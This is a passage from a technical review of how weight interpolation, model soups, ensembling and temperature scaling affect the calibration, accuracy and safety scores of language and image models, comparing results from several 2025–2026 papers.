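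### Instruction following and safety

Interpolation moves the instruction-tuned model back toward the base model, which can't hold a conversation. The table shows what Gemma-3-12B loses, in percent. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from high-school mathematics competitions. ToxiGen scores how well a model avoids producing toxic text, so higher is safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower is safer.

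| | Base | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 19.41 | 47.50 | 76.16 | 77.08 |
| MATH Level 5 | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| WMDP | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

Interpolating to the midpoint halves the calibration error, but the model then fails more than half of the instruction-following tests. At α = 0.9, it keeps nearly all of its skill at instructions and mathematics, but its ToxiGen score drops from 86.4 to 58.2. This drop erases about two thirds of the ToxiGen gain from post-training, and the model's MMLU-Pro ECE is still 43 points. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, is well calibrated at α = 0.9, but its instruction-following accuracy is 39.2%, compared with 73.0% for the instruct model.

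Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using a merged model should test its safety thoroughly. They also argue that merging adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and no merged model is less safe than the base model. Their own measurements slightly contradict the last claim. The Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, while its nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3. All nine Gemma merges also had higher hazardous-knowledge scores than their base model, by up to 2.6 points, though this may only reflect their better accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

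The base model is also the wrong comparison for most uses. Someone who swaps a merged model into a chat product is replacing the instruct model, and the merged model is much less safe than the instruct model.

Averaging every layer with the same α may damage the model more than necessary. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores one continuous block of the post-trained model's layers to their pretrained weights. The method selects the block that gives the most diverse outputs while keeping quality above a threshold. It is designed for diversity rather than calibration, but the same search could minimize ECE while keeping instruction following and safety above set thresholds. Hu and colleagues suggest layer-specific coefficients as future work.

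### Is a flat basin the reason?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss. They argue that post-training moves a model from the broad, flat basin of the base model into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot and predictions are extremely confident. Interpolation moves the weights back toward the flat basin, and flatter minima tend to generalize better and be better calibrated.

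They don't measure sharpness at any point on the path, so this is a hypothesis. The accuracy figures support one part of it. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro never falls below that of the lower endpoint, so there is no barrier between the two models. But as the earlier work on mode connectivity makes clear, we can't infer anything about confidence from the absence of a barrier. Flatness doesn't guarantee calibration either. Stochastic weight averaging is also meant to find flat regions, yet it made a language model's adapters far more overconfident than ordinary fine-tuning did.

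A simpler explanation, which needs no claim about sharpness, accounts for most of the data. The base model has low confidence, the instruct model has very high confidence, and the outputs change gradually in between, so intermediate weights give intermediate confidence. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE rises by 3.5 to 5.5 points with each step from the base model up to α = 0.9, roughly as this explanation predicts. It doesn't explain why the merged models are more accurate than both endpoints, and Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of that either.

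The overconfidence may come from preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor responses that people preferred. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training loss. Unlike log loss, the DPO objective is not a proper scoring rule. If this is right, the sharpness of the minimum doesn't explain the overconfidence, and interpolation works by undoing part of the preference training. Merging the fine-tuned model with the DPO model, instead of the base model with the DPO model, would then recover calibration with less loss of instruction following, which seems worth trying.

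*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions that Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version would make at each layer on MMLU. When the two versions agreed on the answer, their predictions were similar at every layer, but the instruct model's final confidence was inflated. When they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at one intermediate layer. A simple rescaling ought to fix the overconfidence in the first case, since the two versions reach the same answer in nearly the same way.

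The base model's internal signal of its own accuracy may also survive post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction that tracks confidence in the base model's activations could still raise or lower the instruct model's stated confidence. If the signal does survive, interpolating part of the way back to the base weights could plausibly increase its effect on the output, though nobody has tested this.

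All of these accounts assume that instruct models are less well calibrated than their base models, a pattern Hu and colleagues describe as universal. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found exceptions. It tested eight base and instruct pairs on identifying what a user wants from a short request, and measured confidence by the probability of the generated text. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. The three included Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose instruct versions had roughly half the ECE of their base models. On MMLU-Pro, however, the same two instruct models had seven to eleven times the ECE of their base models. The intent classification test used only 500 examples, but it shows that the direction of the effect depends on the task and on how researchers measure confidence. Where the instruct model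 is better calibrated, interpolating toward the base model would probably make calibration worse.

### The case against temperature scaling

When a merged model is better calibrated mainly because it is less confident, temperature scaling is a natural comparison, since it lowers confidence directly. Hu and colleagues argue against temperature scaling in an appendix, but they don't report the ECE of a temperature-scaled instruct model.

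Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a rescaled Gemma-3-12B instruct model would stay at 39.8%, while the midpoint between the base and instruct weights reaches 44.1%. But only about a sixth of the midpoint's gain in calibration came from higher accuracy. If the aim is trustworthy probabilities, temperature scaling may work better, because a well-fitted temperature could remove most of the 53-point calibration error, while the midpoint leaves half of it.

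They also say that merging, unlike temperature scaling, needs no labelled examples for each task. That is true of merging if α is fixed at 0.5 in advance, the default they recommend, but picking the best α for a task needs labels. A temperature can also be chosen without labels. Luo and colleagues did so by making the instruct model's probabilities resemble the base model's on unlabelled questions. Where the two models diverge, their method gives more weight to matching how evenly the model's commitment to its answer is spread over its later layers. Here is the ECE, in points, of three instruct models on multiple-choice questions.

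| Model | Untreated | Temperature from the base model, no labels | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 5.2 | – |

The instruct models started from a lower ECE than in most of the tests by Hu and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, scaling with a single temperature removed 73% to 86% of the error without changing any answers, losing instruction following or weakening safety training. On present evidence, temperature scaling is the better choice for someone who only wants calibrated multiple-choice probabilities.

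The remaining objection to temperature scaling is that it can't improve open-ended text, where the case for merging is stronger. Merging Gemma-3-12B with its base model gave a better combination of usefulness and variety on NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can produce several different good answers. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers to a question, the best merged model scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base model. However, sampling at a higher temperature also makes text more varied, and Hu and colleagues don't include that as a baseline.

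A small step along the path may be a form of temperature scaling. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between image classifiers trained from different random initializations, after reordering the units of one to match the other. About a tenth of the way along, accuracy rose slightly above the nearer endpoint's, by 0.18 points for their widest networks in the main test. The logits there were approximately a constant multiple of the nearer endpoint's. If the same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.9 is roughly equivalent to dividing its logits by a constant, though it also lowers instruction-following accuracy by 34 points.

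### No reference distribution

For the image models, the reference distribution was ImageNet and the shifted sets were known departures from it. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH have no such known relationship to the instruct models' training data. Developers rarely publish the full mixture of conversations, instructions and preference judgments used in post-training, which could even include questions similar to those in the benchmarks.

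*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) proposes treating the instruction-tuning data as the reference distribution and every later test as shifted. Under this sensible reading, all three benchmarks are shifted sets, with no reference set for comparison. Hu and colleagues therefore show that merging lowers ECE on three hard tests, but they can't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with distance from the training data. They also can't show whether an α chosen on familiar data still works on unfamiliar data, which turned out to matter a lot for image models.

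The same α leaves different amounts of overconfidence on different benchmarks. The midpoint between the base and instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B models had an ECE of 14.6 points on BBH, 26.5 on MMLU-Pro and 27.2 on GPQA. Differences in difficulty could explain this as easily as distribution shift.

### Interpolation as a baseline in EpiCaR

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, used interpolation as a baseline for a different kind of fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on mathematics problems by self-training, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and learns from them. The standard version, STaR, keeps only solutions that reach the right answer. Their method, EpiCaR, also uses the wrong ones, by teaching the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. They then interpolated between the base model and each trained model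 in α steps of 0.2.

The table shows accuracy in percent and ECE in points on the MATH problems, with the merged STaR model that Yeom and colleagues selected.

| Model | Accuracy: base | STaR | Merged STaR | EpiCaR | ECE: base | STaR | Merged STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 37.6 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 10.8 |
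| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 | 38.2 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 9.3 | 27.3 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 13.1 |

Merging improved calibration very little here. It lowered STaR's ECE by at most 3.3 points and raised it for Qwen-3-8B. EpiCaR had a lower ECE than the merged model in four of the six cases, with the largest gap for Llama-3-3B, and a higher ECE for the two smallest models.

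In most of these pairs there was no lost calibration to recover, so this isn't a failed replication. Interpolation can only restore calibration that the base model has, and four of the six base models were about as badly calibrated as their STaR versions or slightly worse. The exception is Qwen-3-4B, where self-training tripled the ECE. Its path looks like Gemma's, with ECE rising from 9.3 for the base model to 10.2, 14.3, 19.1, 24.0 and 27.3 as α increased. Yeom and colleagues reported the merge at α = 0.8. At α = 0.4, the ECE would have been about half of STaR's, with accuracy 1.6 points lower. Their choice of α for Qwen-3-8B is harder to defend, since the unmerged STaR model had better accuracy and ECE than the merge they reported.

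Merging worked better on the EpiCaR models. For Qwen-3-8B, the merge at α = 0.6 had an ECE of 11.2 points, compared with 19.6 for the base model and 13.1 for EpiCaR, but it was 1.2 points less accurate than EpiCaR. For Llama-3-8B, merging raised accuracy from 14.4% to 15.0% but also raised ECE from 41.5 to 44.3.

Yeom and colleagues also use a different confidence measure from the one used for multiple-choice options. They ask the model whether its solution is correct and take the probability of "yes" relative to "no". By this measure, even base models can be very overconfident. The 1B Llama model was right 3% of the time and, if it was overconfident throughout, was about 87% confident on average. Different measures of confidence need not agree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probabilities computed from logits with the confidence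 that models state in words. In instruct models, the correlation between the two across tasks and prompts was −0.005, so a merge that improves one may not change the other.

Yeom and colleagues created a clear distribution shift by training models on MATH and testing them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tested the base, STaR and EpiCaR models on GSM8K, but not the merged ones.

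### Output ensembles of a base and an instruct model

None of these papers compares a merged language model with an output ensemble of the base and instruct models it was made from. Hu and colleagues discuss only self-consistency, which samples many answers from one model and takes the most common. They argue that an overconfident instruct model would keep repeating the same wrong answer, but they don't test this.

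Yeom and colleagues measure a version of it with their base and self-trained models, using the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. On 500 MATH problems, the ECE of the Llama-3-8B base model fell from 19.5 points with five samples to 4.7 with thirty. Part of the drop is mechanical, because with five samples the confidence is at least 20% even if all five answers differ, which is too high for a model that is rarely right. Sampling from one model is also different from averaging two, so this result can't replace the missing comparison.

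Kiss and colleagues compared mixing the weights of two image classifiers with mixing their logits, and got the best accuracy by combining the two methods. They report that the combination also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration than a standard logit ensemble. Those classifiers had similar accuracy and confidence, unlike a base model and its instruct version.

For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, the published figures limit how confident an ensemble that averages the base and instruct models' probabilities equally could be. The base model's mean confidence is at most 44.8% and the instruct model's at most 93.1%, so the ensemble's can't exceed 68.9%. The merged model's is about 70.6% by the estimate above. If the ensemble were as accurate as the merged model, it would be overconfident by at most 24.8 points, compared with 26.5 for the merged model. The difference is probably larger,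 because the base and instruct models must sometimes disagree, which lowers the ensemble's confidence, but the ensemble's actual accuracy is unknown.

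## Experiments that recalibrate models before or after averaging

The comparisons so far mostly use models that were not recalibrated after training, so it is hard to tell why an averaged model is overconfident. The cause may be overconfidence in the original models or the averaging itself. A few researchers have tested this more directly by recalibrating the models before averaging or the averaged model afterwards.

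### Soups of temperature-scaled models

In the seeds-only experiment from *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each fine-tuned CLIP model, then built a "calibrated soup" and a "calibrated ensemble" from the scaled models. They plot the ECE of both but give no numbers, and report that scaling the models first did not affect accuracy.

Some algebra shows why accuracy stayed the same. A temperature can become part of a model's weights if the final layer $W_i$ is divided by it. If every model has the same temperature $T$, the soup's final layer is

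$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W_i}{T} = \frac{\bar W}{T}$$

and its other layers are unchanged. The calibrated soup is then the ordinary soup with its logits divided by $T$, which can't change any prediction. The models in this experiment differed only in their random seeds, so their temperatures were probably close. Even temperatures of 1.2 and 1.3 would only shift the shares of two final layers from 50/50 to 52/48.

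For a soup of similar models, it hardly matters whether temperature scaling comes before or after averaging. The resulting calibration depends on whether the members' temperature also suits the soup. It should, at least on ImageNet, because the uncalibrated soup had about the same ECE as its members. A logit ensemble is less confident than a soup of the same models, so the members' temperature is probably too high for the ensemble and would leave it underconfident on ImageNet. Under distribution shift, that lower confidence should improve calibration.

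### BANG

Temperature scaling is harder when the models differ in confidence, as the two endpoints of WiSE-FT do. In an output ensemble, using one temperature per model removes the difference. But a weight average mixes every layer, and the fine-tuned model's overconfidence may come from large values in any of them. Dividing the fine-tuned model's final layer by a constant doesn't change the earlier layers.

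Lin and colleagues work out how much accuracy unequal scale costs in their two-layer model. Each network has two invariant and three spurious features, none of them shared. With a factor $\lambda$ on both layers of the second network, the average's accuracy under shift is approximately

$$1 - \frac{2p^5}{81} - \frac{17p^6}{729} \quad (\lambda = 1), \qquad 1 - \frac{2p^3}{27} - \frac{5p^6}{243} \quad (\lambda > \sqrt5)$$

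where $p$ is again the chance that a random class's version replaces a spurious feature. At $p = 0.9$ these are 97.3% and 93.5%. When the scales are equal, a wrong class wins outright only if all six spurious features point to it, or if five do and the sixth points to the other wrong class. For each wrong class, that happens 0.5% of the time. When the second network dominates, its own three spurious features are enough, and they all point to a given wrong class 2.7% of the time. Ties account for the rest of the errors. By the same count, one network alone is right 86.5% of the time, so an unbalanced average still helps, but less than a balanced one. (The printed formula for a single network gives 91.9%, which seems to undercount ties.)

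BANG, short for balanced averaging, is meant to equalize the pretrained and fine-tuned models during training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with label smoothing, Mixup or both, and then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, as WiSE-FT does. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after averaging.

| Fine-tuned with | ImageNet: before | After | Shifted sets: before | After |
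|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels (WiSE-FT) | 81.3 | 81.7 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Both | 82.9 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 64.9 |

The main result is a rise in accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9% on the shifted sets. About 60% of that gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. The other four sets gained between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The ordinary fine-tuned model was also most overconfident on ImageNet-A, which fits the explanation. The strength of the label smoothing made little difference; with Mixup included, strengths from 0.05 to 0.20 all gave 64.8% or 64.9%.

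### Is confidence the reason BANG works?

Soft labels also made the fine-tuned model more accurate, by 2.8 points on the shifted sets when Lin and colleagues used both kinds. That gain, rather than any change in confidence, might explain why the averaged model improved.

To separate the two, they went back to the ordinary fine-tuned model and reduced its scale. In the main text they describe this as dividing its weights by several constants. The appendix gives the formulas. One version changes only the final layer, and the other changes the whole network:

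$$\hat\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and kept the best one for each shifted set. Changing only the final layer gave 63.0%, no better than WiSE-FT. Changing the whole network gave 64.1%. They say this nearly matches BANG, but it recovers a little over half of BANG's 1.9-point gain.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the second formula is WiSE-FT with a smaller share for the fine-tuned model. Dividing the fine-tuned weights by 4 before an equal average gives the same weights as $\alpha = 0.2$, apart from an overall scale factor. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of lower confidence from the effect of being closer to the pretrained model, and Zhu and colleagues had themselves found evidence that a smaller $\alpha$ is more accurate under shift. The search also used the shifted test sets, which BANG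 didn't need, so the 64.1% is slightly inflated.

Two other results better support the confidence explanation. Flipping, rotating or recoloring the training images didn't reduce overconfidence, and averages built from those models reached only 63.1% to 63.4%. This makes it less likely that any extra augmentation would have worked, though these augmentations also did little for the fine-tuned model's own accuracy. Lin and colleagues also counted the images that the pretrained model and the average got right but the fine-tuned model got wrong, which made up 10.6% of the images for WiSE-FT and 13.4% for BANG. Balanced confidence ought to help on such images, because an overconfident fine-tuned model would override the pretrained model's correct prediction.

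These results are all accuracies. Lin and colleagues don't report an ECE for the BANG average, though they plot confidence against accuracy for the models before averaging, where soft labels reduced overconfidence on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Under shift, BANG's ECE would probably be lower than WiSE-FT's, because averaging in a less confident model should make the average less confident, and accuracy also rose. It is less clear whether it would be lower on ImageNet, where Oh and colleagues measured an ECE of 7.1 points for WiSE-FT. If that model was overconfident throughout, its confidence could fall by about 7 points before it became underconfident, and by about 14 before it was as underconfident as it had been overconfident.

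### Merging models for different tasks

In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that merging works best when the source models are overconfident. But they study a different use of weight averaging, which combines models trained on different tasks into one model that can do them all. This is usually done with task vectors, each of which is a model's fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. Task arithmetic, the simplest method, multiplies each task vector by a coefficient and adds them all to the pretrained weights. More elaborate methods such as TIES, TSVM and EMR-Merging try to prevent interference between tasks.

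The main experiment fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, including car models, textures, traffic signs, satellite images and house numbers. The eight separate models averaged 89.9% accuracy with ordinary labels and 89.8% with label smoothing of 0.1. After merging, the two groups differed widely in accuracy. The table shows mean accuracy (%) over the eight tasks for the smaller of two CLIP models.

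| Merging method | Ordinary sources | Smoothed sources | Smoothed sources, after DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| TSVM | 83.3 | 60.7 | 81.5 |
| EMR-Merging | 88.5 | 39.2 | 70.3 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0 | 72.5 | 69.0 |

Mixup and focal loss (a training loss that also discourages confidence) reduced merged accuracy by a similar amount. The accuracy of task arithmetic fell to 52.3% with Mixup and 55.5% with focal loss. When Yoshida and colleagues varied the strength of label smoothing, the unsmoothed sources were strongly overconfident, those smoothed at 0.01 were well calibrated, and those smoothed at 0.1 were underconfident. Merged accuracy fell with each increase in smoothing, so even the well-calibrated sources produced a less accurate merged model than the overconfident ones.

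DisTaC makes each source model more confident before merging. It trains a copy of the model, the student, to match the original's predictions on unlabelled images while dividing the student's logits by 10. If the original has a margin of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, the student needs a margin of 20 to match it. Without the division, a margin of 20 gives a confidence close to 1. In practice, the student trains for only 500 steps, and a penalty keeps it near its starting weights, so it gets only part of the way to that margin. The 500 steps took about three seconds on two GPUs. DisTaC doesn't always help, since it lowered accuracy for Iso-CTS on this model.

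Yoshida and colleagues show that a calibration penalty shifts each task vector in a direction that can raise the merged model's log loss, by an amount proportional to the penalty's strength. The shift can also lower the loss, so their result doesn't show that harm is likely. A simpler explanation for why low confidence would hurt is that merging shrinks each model's contribution and adds disturbance from the other seven tasks. If merging halves the margins, a margin of 6 becomes 3 and survives an opposing disturbance of 2, but a margin of 3 becomes 1.5 and doesn't.

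The effect is much less consistent for language models. For each of three RoBERTa and Llama-2 models, Yoshida and colleagues merged versions fine-tuned on four text classification tasks, using four merging methods. Merging low-confidence models gave higher accuracy than merging ordinary ones in six of the twelve combinations and lower accuracy in the other six, with the largest drop (58.3% to 38.3%) for Llama-2 with TIES. The evidence that low confidence harms merging therefore comes mainly from the image results.

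They advise merging overconfident models and then applying temperature scaling to the result. This is sensible, since temperature scaling doesn't change predictions, but they don't test it. They report the merged models' accuracy but not their ECE.

### Do BANG and DisTaC conflict?

BANG and DisTaC both use soft labels during fine-tuning, but with opposite effects on accuracy. The settings differ in how useful the other models in the merge are for the task being tested. BANG averages a fine-tuned model with a pretrained one that is already 68.3% accurate on ImageNet and more accurate than the fine-tuned model on some of the shifted sets. If the fine-tuned model is overconfident, it outweighs the pretrained model's useful contributions. In DisTaC's multi-task merging, the other seven models have learned nothing about the task being tested, so their contributions are mostly noise, and it helps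 if the model trained on that task is highly confident.

The two papers also use different test data. Yoshida and colleagues test each task on its own reference distribution, while BANG's gains are all on shifted data. On ImageNet itself, which is not shifted, BANG's results are consistent with DisTaC's. Averaging with the pretrained model raised accuracy by 0.4 points for the ordinary fine-tuned model and lowered it by 1.5 points for the low-confidence model trained with Mixup.

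Both papers also identify imbalance between models as a problem. When Yoshida and colleagues trained one of the eight tasks at ten times the learning rate, its task vector became five to seven times as long, and the accuracy of task arithmetic dropped from 70.4% to 63.6%. If two perpendicular task vectors have lengths 5 and 1, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer and only 0.20 with the shorter. This is much like Lin and colleagues' proposition, with task vector length in place of the scale $\lambda$. Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the long vector, because stretching a short one quickly ruins the model.

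So the findings don't contradict each other, but neither covers a model soup, whose ingredients are all fine-tuned on the same task. A soup has less interference than a multi-task merge and less imbalance than WiSE-FT, provided its ingredients had similar training settings. The greedy soups in *Model soups* mixed ingredients trained with and without soft labels, and the imbalance argument suggests that the sharper ones had disproportionate influence. This would be worth checking, because fitting a temperature to each ingredient and dividing its final layer by that temperature takes little compute. However, Lin and colleagues' final-layer test suggests that this fix may not be enough.

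### The order of scaling and averaging in output ensembles

Researchers disagree more openly about output ensembles, where the order of recalibration and averaging does matter. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* applies temperature scaling before averaging. It combines a standard model, which is more accurate on the reference data, with a "robust" model, which is trained to avoid spurious features and is more accurate under shift. The method sets each model's temperature so that its mean confidence on held-out reference data equals its accuracy on that data. Binary search can find this temperature because mean confidence always falls as the temperature rises. The ensemble then averages the two models' probabilities.

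Over eleven natural shifts, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Reference data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Scaling before averaging has the same motivation as BANG, which is to keep a model with much larger logits from determining every answer by itself. This problem does not arise if the two models are miscalibrated by the same amount.

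In theory, adding two models' logits is the most accurate way to combine them if both are calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the models' outputs are independent given the true class. Under these conditions, if one model gives class A a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.7, the odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 multiply to 28 to 3, a probability of 0.90. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, which is too low. The experiments average probabilities anyway because this was somewhat more reliable under shift. Soup ingredients are far from independent in this sense, so adding their logits would count much of the same evidence several times.

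The ensemble's behavior under shift depends on the features that the standard model relies on. In one dataset, the training photographs of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted ones show brown bears and polar bears. A cue such as a sloth bear's shaggy mane is missing from the shifted photographs, so the standard model has low confidence and the robust model determines the ensemble's prediction. If the cue instead points to the wrong class, as in some artificial datasets, the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of the two models. In either case, the two models usually remain badly calibrated on the shifted data, even after scaling on the reference data. Like BANG, this method uses calibration to improve accuracy.

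Rahaman and Thiery recommend the reverse order, averaging the probabilities first and then fitting one temperature to the pooled prediction, because temperature-scaled members made a badly underconfident ensemble on CIFAR-100. A temperature below 1 corrects this underconfidence. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns pooled probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.84 and 0.16.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibrating models before and after averaging them on natural shifts, and found that calibrating first works better on shifted data. They add that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on the reference data, which probably explains the disagreement.

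| | Reference: accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Shifted: accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, scaled | 80 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Scale each model, then average | 82 | 77 | −5 | 63 | 66 | +3 |
| Average, then scale | 82 | 82 | 0 | 63 | 72 | +9 |

Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident on reference data, while distribution shift pushes it toward overconfidence, so the two errors partly cancel. Scaling after averaging improves calibration on reference data, but the underconfidence it removes would have offset some of the overconfidence under shift. Rahaman and Thiery argue for scaling last using results on reference data, and Roschewitz and colleagues argue for scaling first using results on shifted data, so both can be right.

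The cancellation is partly luck, since nothing guarantees that the members disagree by the right amount for a particular shift. The cancellation also explains another finding by Roschewitz and colleagues. Adding a few unrelated texture pictures to the calibration data was the most effective method for single models under shift. For ensembles, it was better to calibrate the members first and leave the pictures out, because they worsened the trade-off between calibration on reference data and on shifted data. Averaging probably already lowers confidence in the way the pictures do, so an ensemble doesn't need them.

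### What to do with a soup and only reference data

The simplest procedure is to build the soup and then fit one temperature to it on held-out reference data. Scaling the ingredients first gains little if they have similar confidence, and if they don't, a temperature fitted to the finished soup accounts for how they were mixed. For a greedy soup, the held-out data should exclude the examples used to choose the ingredients. Selection favors models that happen to do well on those examples, so the soup's accuracy on them is slightly too high, and a temperature fitted to them would be slightly too low.

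The same applies to a WiSE-FT average. For the standard fine-tuned model that Oh and colleagues tested, scaling did about as well under shift as averaging with the pretrained weights. Doing both could well beat either, but they report the two only separately.

For someone who expects shifted data, the advice about texture pictures seems to apply to soups too, because a soup is a single model. Roschewitz and colleagues tested only ordinary networks and output ensembles, however. Whether the resulting underconfidence on the reference data is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A hospital that moves a soup to new scanners may accept a few more referrals to specialists in exchange for fewer confident errors. If there is enough compute for several forward passes, scaling the ingredients and averaging their probabilities gives a safety margin that the soup lacks.

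None of this tells the practitioner how large the remaining error is. If a model's mean confidence equals its accuracy on the reference data, then on shifted data

$$\text{signed gap} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence}$$

and a temperature fitted on reference data affects only the second term. The fine-tuned CLIP model tested by Oh and colleagues is a good illustration. Its accuracy fell by 37.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-A. After scaling on ImageNet its ECE on ImageNet-A was still 18.0, so its mean confidence can have fallen by only about 20 points, if it matched accuracy on ImageNet and was too high throughout on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, the same temperature left an ECE of just 4.8. A temperature high enough for ImageNet-A would make the model badly underconfident on ImageNet-R, so no single value works for every shift.

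Temperature scaling also can't fix the order of predictions by confidence. In a two-class problem, dividing every logit by the same number leaves that order unchanged. If the hospital sends its least certain 10% of X-rays to a specialist, it sends the same ones before and after scaling, and a wrong answer that was more confident than most right ones remains so. Averaging can change the order because it changes the predictions themselves, which is one good reason to average even when the ECE doesn't change.

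Labels from the new distribution are needed only to measure accuracy, since mean confidence can be computed without them. If accuracy is about 60%, labelling 200 examples would estimate it with a standard error of 3.5 points. That is too imprecise for fine temperature tuning, but easily precise enough to detect a 12-point gap between confidence and accuracy.
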